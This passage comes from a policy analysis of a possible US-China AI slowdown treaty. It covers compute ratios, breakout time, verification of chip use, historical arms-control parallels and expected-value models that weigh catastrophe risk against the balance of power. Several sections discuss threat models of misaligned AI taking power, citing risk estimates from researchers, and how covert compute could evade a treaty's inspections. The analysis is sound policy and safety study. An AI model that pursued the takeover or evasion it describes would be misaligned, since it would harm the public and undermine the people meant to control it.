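| The United States freezes and China doubles | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 | 7.5 months |
| Each adds 1 unit a year for five years | 15 | 6 | 2.5 to 1 | 4.3 months |
| Equal cap of 1 unit | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | None |

A proportional limit, as in the first two rows, keeps the gap. An equal cap of 1 unit erases it and would require the United States to switch off nine-tenths of its chips, which no American government is likely to accept. An equal cap of 10 units would restrict only the United States, while China could grow as fast as it could get chips. Equal yearly additions would cut the ratio from 10 to 1 to 2.5 to 1 in five years.

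If the agreement instead caps each training run at 0.5 units, both countries can train equally good models. While each country is doing one such run, the United States has 9.5 of its 10 units left for running models and China has 0.5 of its 1, so the American advantage in running them is 19 to 1, up from 10 to 1. If AI can do research, the extra American copies could find better training methods, so a cap on training runs alone might not stop the United States from increasing its lead.

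The United States would therefore ask for a proportional freeze and China for equality. They could compromise on limits that converge. If China's allowance doubled over five years while the American one stayed the same, the United States would lose about three months of its lead, no more than the error in measuring it. The agreement could tie each increase to inspection results, which would give China a reason to comply.

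### Chip controls and shared benefits

During a freeze on total compute, export controls on chips add little, because the freeze already limits China to its share. The controls matter for what happens after the freeze. If Washington lifted its controls on chipmaking machines, China could build chip factories during the agreement and expand much faster once it ended. Washington would therefore want to keep those controls, and Beijing would want them lifted. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, expects the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing.

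The United States could keep its export controls on chipmaking machines but sell China enough chips to fill its agreed share, for use in data centres that inspectors can visit. This would give China an immediate benefit without helping it build its own supply. But China may not find the offer very attractive, since it has already turned away Nvidia's H200 to protect its own chipmakers.

The leader could also share what AI produces. New medicines and safety research would benefit China without giving it more compute. Access to American models would be worth more, but Washington could withdraw it in a crisis, so Beijing would probably value it less. China could, however, keep any chips it received. In the example, one extra unit for civilian use would double China's compute, and if China diverted that unit after leaving the agreement, the American lead would shrink by more than three months.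 Civilian nuclear aid has been diverted in this way. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974.

### Duration, exit and breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that quits the slowdown agreement needs to return to full pace. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. In AI, breakout time depends mostly on hardware. A company that already has chips running models for customers can start training on them within days, while one that has to wait for new chips may need a year or more.

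If one side quits, its head start at full pace is

detection delay + rival's breakout time − quitter's breakout time.

The detection delay is zero if a state leaves openly. Suppose both sides have a breakout time of three months and each would need four months to notice that the other had cheated. The cheater then gets a four-month head start. If the agreed pace is half the normal one, that head start equals two months of normal progress. China could not overcome a seven-month US lead with this gain, but the United States could extend its lead to nine months.

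Suppose the United States needs two months to return to full pace and China needs 12. If the United States leaves the agreement openly, it gets a ten-month head start. If China leaves secretly and the United States takes four months to notice, the United States still reaches full pace six months before China does. In practice, such an agreement would hold back only China. A Chinese government that understood this would refuse to sign, or would keep chips in reserve. If both sides need about the same time to return to full pace, neither can gain much by leaving first.

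Breakout times should also not be too short, since a rumour of cheating could then send both sides back to full speed within weeks. Destroying chips would lengthen breakout times, but the United States would recover first, because it can replace chips much faster. It would be fairer for each side to put the same share of its chips in storage, under seals that the other's inspectors could check.

The expiry date affects the balance too. A freeze at 10 to 1 would stop China from using whatever its chip industry learns to make, so a longer term would favour the United States in compute. But the agreement would not stop China from building power stations and robots, and China's breakout time would fall as its chip factories improved. If the agreement ended after three years, China would probably still be short of chips, but after ten years it might not be. A term of about five years, with a review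 before it ends, seems a reasonable compromise, because either side could correct a bad estimate before it did much harm.

### What each side can verify

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so production and sales records can show roughly how many each country has, apart from smuggled ones. Large data centres are also hard to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts including cooling, as much as a small city, and its buildings and power lines are visible from satellites. But chip counts give only an upper limit on how much computing a country could do, and power use shows that the chips are running but not what they are used for.

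Inspections could show how developers use the chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors can later check the developer's account of the training run. Neither side will want a rival to see its model weights, so inspectors would need a way to confirm compliance without taking anything valuable. The methods for this are still immature.

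A ban on certain kinds of research is harder to verify because a few people can do some of the work without many chips. Whistle-blowers are the best source of evidence about breaches, and they are more likely to come forward in a democracy. An American engineer who reports a breach can go to Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about one could go to prison.

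The Soviet Union showed how much a closed state can hide. It joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers. Anthrax from one of its sites killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and Moscow blamed bad meat. The West learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Hardware was harder to conceal, and in 1983 American satellites found a large radar that the Soviet Union had built near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

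Democracies can keep secrets too, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably worry about classified American projects or companies that use their best models in private. But China can learn a lot from American newspapers, court cases and company accounts, while the United States has to rely more on satellites and spies. A closed state can probably hide much more research than an open one but only a little more hardware, so limits on hardware are fairer to both sides than bans on research.

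Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, estimates that about 99% of compute is in data centres that governments could declare, and thinks a covert project could not keep pace (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Whether he is right depends on how strict the limits are, and a stricter slowdown needs stricter inspections. In the example, the two countries have 11 units of compute, so 1% is 0.11 units. If each country may use 0.5 units for research, a state that hid 0.11 units would have about a fifth more than it was allowed. If the cap were 0.05 units, the hidden chips alone would be more than twice the cap.

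Better algorithms could matter more than hidden chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithmic progress makes training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. A state that secretly kept up that rate for two years would become about 12 times as efficient (3.5² ≈ 12), more than enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage in chips. But it probably could not do so, because most such progress seems to need large experiments. A participant in *AI 2040*, an online discussion of Kokotajlo's plan, estimates that about 90% of it depends on scale. If only the remaining tenth continued, the gain would be about 13% a year (3.5^0.1 ≈ 1.13). The 90% figure is one person's estimate, and the safety of any agreement based on counting chips depends heavily on it.

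### The Washington Naval Treaty

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleship tonnage to a ratio of 5:5:3. The Americans and the British could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. The five countries also agreed, with few exceptions, not to build new battleships for ten years.

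The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, wanted to base the ratios on existing strength, including ships under construction. This caused an argument about what counted as existing, because Japan insisted that its new battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans wanted to scrap, was already complete. Japan kept it, and in return the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two. Negotiators who froze compute at its present level would have the same argument about chips on order and half-built data centres.

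Japan had asked for 70% of the American total instead of 60%. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be 50% larger than the defender's. The American fleet would fall just short of that margin at a ratio of 10 to 7 but exceed it at 10 to 6. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would accept 60% if he held firm. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan harder to attack and did more for its security than a few extra battleships would have.

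The treaty ended an expensive race, but countries competed in whatever it left out. It limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so all the main navies built more cruisers. Japan and Italy also built some heavier than the rules allowed, and the treaty provided no inspectors. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits on total tonnage to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Many Japanese officers regarded the ratios as a national humiliation. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that November, partly out of anger at the London treaty, and he died the following year.

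In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then started building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. But the United States had far more industry, and in 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70%. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the size of the American fleet in 1941 to about 30% by 1944, which was one reason to attack soon.

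The 5:3 ratio had therefore been generous to Japan relative to what each country could have built, and Japan resented it anyway. A public ratio of 10 to 1 in compute would be even harder for a Chinese leader to defend at home. Negotiators could make the terms easier to defend by not publishing a single ratio and by giving China some security in return, as the promise about Pacific bases did for Japan. The treaty's collapse also shows why breakout times matter, since Japan was free to leave but, by leaving, started a race it was bound to lose.

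### The SALT talks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969 and produced their first agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The negotiations took two and a half years. Talks of that length would use up most of a three-year AI transition.

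The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 launchers for land-based missiles, while the United States kept 1,054. President Nixon could accept the lower number because America had more bombers and could put several warheads on one missile, which the Soviet Union could not yet do. Critics paid more attention to the totals than to these advantages, and Congress adopted a resolution by Senator Henry Jackson asking for equal numbers in any later treaty. SALT II, signed in 1979, gave each side the same ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers, due to fall to 2,250. The Senate never approved it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but both governments mostly kept to its limits until 1986. A leading state can evidently resent unequal numbers too, even when its advantages elsewhere make up for them.

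The worst omission was multiple warheads. The United States led in this technology in 1972 and did not press hard to limit it. Within a few years the Soviet Union had it too, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated for Nixon, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. An American negotiator today might likewise want to leave AI-run research out of an agreement because the United States is ahead in it. If China then caught up, the agreement would not cover either side's most dangerous capability.

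The SALT negotiators counted launchers because satellites could detect silos and submarines. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, so each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so SALT II counted every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them. An AI agreement could likewise count every advanced chip at a site as available for training, whatever the owner says it is used for. This would overstate how much training each side was doing, but neither could gain by lying about how it used its chips.

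### The published plans

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes a joint slowdown in which the United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, and each regulates its own companies. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040. According to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

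That growth is a weakness if the aim is to keep the balance steady. The plan limits AI research, where the United States is ahead, but allows an industrial boom, in which China would start ahead. Unless the allies pooled their industry, China could gain more from ten years of such growth than from any change in its AI models. According to the participant in *AI 2040* quoted above, the plan's creators also expect the treaty to fall apart eventually, so the terms of exit matter more than usual.

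The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American regulation and extending it into international coordination. One reason it gives is that American regulation would also slow China. Chinese compliance would then matter less at first, but the United States would give up some bargaining power, since China could get an American slowdown without promising anything.

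Avi Parrack of Forethought treats compute as the main American advantage. On that reasoning, the United States can accept a slowdown that preserves the ratio of its compute to its rival's, but it should reject an equal cap on total or research compute. ChinaTalk also names Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment among those who have described how the United States might slow down. If ChinaTalk is right that the country could slow down alone and keep its lead, American negotiators don't have to accept bad terms.

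The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would go furthest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The main threshold is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for one training run, well below what recent frontier models have used. Both countries have far more chips than they need to reach that threshold, so the limit would end the American advantage in training new models. But the draft would still allow today's safe uses of AI, and the United States could run many more copies of existing models than China could.

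MIRI's draft treats the balance of power as less important than the risk of extinction, which makes sense for people who think that risk is high. The low threshold makes hidden chips more valuable, so much of the draft deals with verification. Scher and colleagues think their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

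### The US-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not announced any limits on it. They held a first discussion at trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on September 24, the day President Xi came to the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Trump's account of the Chinese position was at best incomplete, since Xi used the visit to call for safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

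Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the summit led to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the U.S. statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

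After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which appeared in writing but covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

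China says publicly that AI must stay under human control and that every country has a right to develop it. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more communication to guard against safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for equal rights to develop AI regardless of a country's size, strength or social system, and opposes efforts to obstruct other countries. These principles would be hard to reconcile with a proportional freeze or continued chip controls, but equal or converging limits would fit them better.

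The American position is less consistent. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. His government had tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA quotes Guo Shan of Hutong Research, who thinks the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips has probably reduced the chance of safety talks, because Chinese officials no longer know whom to talk to in Washington. The two presidents are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

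In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends "AI safety in parallel", a more modest approach than a treaty. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could be a practical first step. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. These steps would not slow AI down, but they would give each government officials who know what its companies are doing, and no agreement on limits could work without such officials.

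## Weighing the change in power against the risk avoided

To judge a slowdown, a government has to weigh the change in who holds power after the AI transition against the change in the chance that the transition ends in disaster. One way to put both on the same scale is to calculate a single expected value. Let r be the chance of a catastrophe, meaning that people lose control of AI or that great powers fight a major war. Let q be the chance that authoritarian states shape the outcome if there is no catastrophe, and v the value of that outcome. A catastrophe is worth 0 and an outcome shaped by democracies is worth 1. Someone who thinks authoritarian rule would be worse than a catastrophe can make v negative.

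If there is no catastrophe, the average value is (1 − q) × 1 + q × v, or 1 − q(1 − v). The expected value is therefore

(1 − r)(1 − q(1 − v)).

Suppose that r is 20% and q is 10% on the fast path, and that a slowdown cuts r to 10%. If v is 0.5, the fast path is worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The slowdown is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.5q), where q is now its value under the slowdown, so the slowdown is better as long as q is below about 31%. That threshold falls to 20% if v is 0, and to about 14% if v is −1. If v is above about 0.88, the slowdown is better even if it makes an authoritarian-led outcome certain.

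For other inputs, let k be the chance of avoiding catastrophe on the fast path divided by the same chance on the slow path. The slowdown breaks even when

q on the slow path = k × (q on the fast path) + (1 − k)/(1 − v).

The table gives this break-even q when r is 20% and q is 10% on the fast path.

| r with the slowdown | v = 0.5 | v = 0 | v = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
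| 15% | 21% | 15% | 12% |
| 10% | 31% | 20% | 14% |
| 5% | 40% | 24% | 16% |

In the second row, the slowdown adds no safety, so any rise in q is a loss, and it is worth having only if it makes an authoritarian-led outcome less likely. In the first row, the slowdown makes a catastrophe more likely, for instance by leaving more years in which a war could start, so it has to lower q just to offset that added risk.

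The method treats all catastrophes as equally bad. But some great-power wars would leave most people alive, so a reader who mainly fears war might count only part of the probability of war in r.

### How much safety the extra time buys

Few people have published estimates of how the risk falls with extra time, and these are mostly personal judgements. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time they provide for safety work. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and provides about ten years. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D a small team inside a company works with little support.

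Elsewhere he puts the chance that AI with aims its developers did not intend takes power at about 40%. If Anthropic were ahead by three months, he would put it at perhaps 20%. If the lead were two or three years and spent well on safety, he expects the risk would be substantially lower, but he gives no number. The difference between these two figures does not measure the effect of a three-month lead, because the 40% covers many possible situations and the 20% assumes the leading developer is fairly careful.

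*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months, and calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of that plan. This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's estimate of 20%, although he appears to have helped write the roadmap, which carries a warning that it is a very rough draft. According to Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. That is a good reason to take his forecasts of capabilities seriously, but weaker support for his estimates of a takeover, which nobody can check against past cases.

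Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The question was about what AI might try to do, so the answers don't show whether it would succeed or how much a delay would help.

How fast the risk falls matters as much as its starting level. If each extra year of safety work halves the risk r, then r falls from 20% to 14% in six months and to 10% in a year. If each year removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, reaching 10% takes six and a half years, and the balance of power has much longer to shift.

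The timing of the extra months matters too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built AI with general human-level abilities but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes safety research would progress very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about a year, and then slow down as the easier problems run out. The roadmap likewise recommends a pause once AI can do most safety research itself.

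However, a month of lead is also worth most late in the transition, because AI is then speeding up its own development. Greenblatt adds that even cutting compute five- or tenfold might not gain much calendar time when progress is that fast. A government that expects safety work to be most productive then should therefore be reluctant to use up its whole lead early.

Extra time also adds risks. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is large relative to all other risks, and tends to increase it otherwise. Those other risks include synthetic biology, which a well-behaved superintelligence could help to control. He also mentions a hardware overhang, in which chips accumulate during a delay and let AI advance abruptly when the delay ends.

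The added risk of war during a longer transition can offset much of a slowdown's benefit. Suppose slowing the transition from three years to ten cuts the chance of losing control from 18% to 8%, but the chance of a major war is 1% a year on either path. The total risk then falls only from about 20% to 17%. With v at 0 and q starting at 10%, the slowdown is worthwhile only if q stays below about 14%, compared with 20% in the first example.

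### The chance that authoritarian states shape the outcome

Converting a change in the lead into a change in q requires some assumptions. A rough method is to assume that whoever is ahead at the decisive moment shapes the outcome, and that errors in forecasts of the lead at that moment are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five months. About two-thirds of forecasts would then be right to within five months, and a forecast lead of 6.5 months over China would leave China about a 10% chance of being ahead.

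The table compares four cases in which a slowdown means a year at half pace, which gives safety researchers six extra months. On the assumption that an extra year would halve the risk, those six months lower r from 20% to 14%. The value of an authoritarian-led outcome is 0.5.

| Case | Forecast lead (months of normal progress) | q | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 6.5 | 10% | 0.76 |
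| Democratic slowdown, China at full pace | 0.5 | 46% | 0.66 |
| Democratic slowdown, China at three-quarters pace | 3.5 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Joint slowdown | 6.5 | 10% | 0.82 |

On these assumptions, a slowdown by democracies alone does about as much good as harm if China also slows down because it has less work to copy, and does net harm if China does not. A joint slowdown is better than either case because it lowers r without raising q. The table leaves out cheating, which could reduce that advantage.

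The assumption that the leader shapes the outcome is probably too strong, since a lead of a few months would rarely decide a war. If being ahead gave China only a 50% chance of shaping the outcome, q would rise from 5% to 12% in the third case. The democratic slowdown would then be worth about 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the fast path.

The chance q must also include the risk that the United States becomes authoritarian. If China accounts for 10% and American democracy has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, q is about 15% after three years and 26% after ten, even if China gains nothing. With v at 0, a slowdown from three years to ten that halved r from 20% to 10% would then fall just short of being worthwhile, because the break-even q is about 25%. If the annual chance of breakdown were instead 0.7%, the rate at which Free countries have lost that rating, q would rise only from 12%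 to 16%, and the slowdown would be clearly worthwhile.

### How bad an authoritarian-led outcome would be

Many arguments for racing take a low v for granted. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, breaks the case for racing into four claims. The first is that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. The second is that it would be good if the United States got it. The third is that the United States can get it soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The fourth is that trying is still the best choice after allowing for how China and others would react. He says people usually argue about the fourth claim and treat the other three as background assumptions.

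One argument for the second claim is that the Chinese government jails critics and has interned people whom its software flagged, and it might do the same to more people if nobody could resist it. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator could use superintelligence to make totalitarian rule last. Rendall and colleagues consider that fear reasonable but argue that an American monopoly could also empower dictators in the United States.

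An American-led outcome may also be worth less than 1. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the Chinese-led value to the American-led one. If a reader values a Chinese-led world at 0.5 and an American-led one at 0.8, the ratio is about 0.63. In the first example, the slowdown is then worthwhile until q reaches about 39% instead of 31%.

#### Would it be permanent?

Much of the disagreement about v is about how long authoritarian control would last. A government that fell after 20 years would do great harm, but people could recover from it. Suppose a permanent authoritarian outcome is worth 0 and a temporary one 0.9. The results below use these values and the first example's figures for r and q.

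| Chance that it is permanent | v | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 21% |

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state to build superintelligence could easily disarm all its rivals and then stay on top. Someone who accepts this should expect Chinese control to last if China wins. But the same reasoning applies to an American victory, and the paper points out that the winner might not remain stable internally. It also quotes Amodei's earlier hope that democracies could turn superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

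It is inconsistent to assume, without a reason, that AI makes a dictatorship's dominance permanent but leaves a democracy's easy to reverse. One possible reason is that voters can replace the people who control a democracy's AI, but this holds only while elections still decide who controls it.

A Chinese lead is much less frightening if no country can dominate the others. China would have more influence over trade, technical standards and its neighbours, but other states would keep their own governments and any nuclear weapons they have. In that case, v could be close to 1 for people outside China's reach and much lower for people in Taiwan.

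#### Whose values do the scoring?

The scale gives a democratic outcome the top score by definition, which many people would not accept. A Chinese official would reverse the scores. People in countries outside the contest may see less difference between the outcomes, and in a Gallup poll, more people worldwide disapproved than approved of each of the two powers. A British or Japanese government can reasonably score the outcomes by its own citizens' values, but it should not expect its score to persuade Beijing or New Delhi.

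The score also depends on what a person values. Someone who cares mainly about health and long life might give a score close to 1 to a world under an authoritarian government that cured diseases and shared the cures. Someone who cares mainly about political freedom, or about future generations who could never regain it, might give the same world a very low score.

Negative values of v need a special argument, because they imply that people would be better off dead than under such a government. About three-quarters of the world's people live in autocracies, and few of them would say that their own lives are worse than death. A negative v therefore makes sense only for rule far crueller than almost anything that exists today. Yet politicians may act as if v were negative without saying so. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" could lead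 officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. A value above 0.5 seems easier to defend, unless one is fairly confident that AI would make authoritarian control permanent.

#### Does the leader affect the risk of catastrophe?

The formula also assumes that r is the same whoever leads. Some people think the Chinese leadership would be quicker to stop a dangerous system because it is so afraid of losing power. But its officials may be afraid to report a problem, as Soviet officials were before and after the Chernobyl accident, and Chinese companies publish less safety research than American ones. If the risk were 10% under democratic leadership and 20% under authoritarian leadership, raising q from 10% to 30% would add two percentage points to the average risk.

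### The cost of waiting

A slowdown also delays whatever good AI would do. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once therefore raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

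(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 33% (1 − 40/60). The 97% figure also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, whereas a slowdown would only postpone the launch.

When Bostrom allows for delay, the best waiting time is usually short. If the initial risk is low, an immediate launch is best for people alive today, unless safety research is so fast that waiting a couple of months would meaningfully reduce the risk. At higher risks, the best delay is typically a few years. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and the work is soon finished if it is very fast. Discounting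 later years of life usually lengthens the best delay, as does an aversion to risking one's life. The best launch date is earlier for old and sick people than for young and healthy ones.

The death rate gives a rough estimate of this loss for the formula. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI would have immediately prevented all of these deaths, a one-year delay reduces the value of the slow path by less than 1%, and a seven-year delay by about 5%. The seven-year delay lowers the break-even q in the first example from 31% to about 22% when v is 0.5, and from 20% to 16% when v is 0. These figures probably overstate the loss, since new treatments take years to test and distribute, and weaker AI could deliver some of them during the slowdown.

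In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. If future generations count equally, a few years' delay matters very little compared with a small change in the risk of extinction. In the online version, he stresses that he left out other important factors, and in a reply to a critic he says that he would not endorse counting only people alive now, all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But for many parameter settings, Bostrom prefers to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause before full deployment, rather than race throughout.

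His models contain no rival state, but one of the earlier models he describes, by Binder (2021), is easy to extend. In that model, it is best to delay launch for as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than other dangers lower the chance of surviving until then. A shift in power can count as one of those dangers. Suppose r is 20%, q is 10%, v is 0, and each further year of slowdown adds two points to q. The second factor in the formula then falls from 0.90 to 0.88, or by 2.2%. Another year is worthwhile only if it cuts r by at least 1.8 points, or about 2.4 points if one also counts the deaths. A government could check each year whether safety research still met this threshold, and end the slowdown when it no longer did.

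### What each position assumes

The main positions on the pace of AI differ most in r. The table gives illustrative risks that would make each position reasonable, not figures its supporters have published. It again starts with q at 10% and sets v to 0, which is unfavorable to slowdowns.

| Position | r on the fast path | r with the slowdown | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 2% | 1% | 11% |
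| Slow within the lead | 20% | 14% | 16% |
| Slow jointly | 40% | 15% | 36% |
| Stop | 95% | 20% | 94% |

People who want to race ahead, as Trump does, have to believe either that the risk is small or that delay would barely reduce it. If the risk is 2%, a slowdown that raises q by more than one point is a mistake. The view that the risk is small is close to the dominance doctrine, whose supporters expect the builders of superintelligence to stay in control of it. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the American lead to work on safety is more cautious, but Rendall and colleagues object that it needs a willing government, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is one.

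Slowing down only as much as the lead allows, as Amodei proposes, makes sense if the risk is serious and a few months of work can reduce it noticeably. If safety research needs decades, the position is hard to defend, because no likely lead would be long enough. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes a variant in which American companies go only as fast as China would go by default. If Chinese progress depends mostly on leaked American models and methods, the United States would give up almost nothing by slowing down early.

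Supporters of a joint slowdown think that a few months would not be enough but that years would help a great deal. They can disagree about v, because if both sides slow down and q stays the same, any reduction in r is a gain whether an authoritarian-led outcome is worth 0.9 or 0. But they must believe that the agreement would hold, since q could rise sharply if one side cheated successfully.

The balance of power hardly matters to people who want to stop AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, stopping is worthwhile even if it makes an authoritarian-led outcome very likely. The roadmap considers a company that would act on similar reasoning on its own. The company would stop making its models more capable, let others overtake it and give them its safety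 research. The roadmap acknowledges that competitors might not use the research successfully, and that company leaders would be very unlikely to agree to this.

Someone who expects AI to resemble earlier technologies, a view Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", fits none of these positions well. Supporters of this view expect AI to take over much human work without ending civilisation or letting one country defeat all the others. For them r is low and v is fairly high, so a slowdown would mostly reduce growth and delay new medicines.

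Two people can therefore agree completely about China and still disagree about whether to slow down. Better evidence on whether extra time makes AI safer would probably do more to settle this disagreement than another estimate of how far China lags in AI.

### Common errors

Some arguments treat a lead in AI as a victory. They end when the United States builds advanced AI first and don't explain what it does next, which Mateusz finds is true of most advocates of racing. He notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. A lead in AI might improve the United States' bargaining position with China without letting it dictate terms. An argument that relies on a lead therefore needs to explain how having the better model would change what the other government does.

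Another error is to assume that China would progress at the same pace if the United States slowed down. Forecasters are probably making this error if they subtract the whole American delay from the American lead without stating how much of China's progress comes from following the United States.

Double counting is harder to spot because each part of the argument can be correct. Suppose an analyst gives China a 10% chance of dominance through better models, 10% through military AI and 10% through faster growth, then adds these to get 30%. If all three depend on China getting enough chips, they may occur together, and the combined chance could be little more than 10%. Double counting is likely when the same chips, factories or stolen models appear under several headings, each with its own probability.

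People who treat a regime type as permanent tend to write "America" when they mean democracy and "China" when they mean dictatorship, even when discussing the world ten years from now. Their estimates leave out the chance that either government changes in a given year. This exaggerates the benefit of an American lead if American democracy is at risk. It can also exaggerate the harm of a Chinese lead, since China may have a different leader before the transition ends.

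People often compare a realistic slowdown, with cheating, theft and abuse of power, to an idealised fast path that leads straight to a safe American superintelligence. But thieves can steal models during a race too, and companies in a hurry have less time to test what they build. The roadmap predicts that developers will behave much less reasonably in practice than it recommends. Supporters of a slowdown can make the opposite mistake by assuming that governments will use every extra month well. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, so an estimate of r for the slow path should include the chance that researchers get the time but not the access, money or computing power they need to use it.
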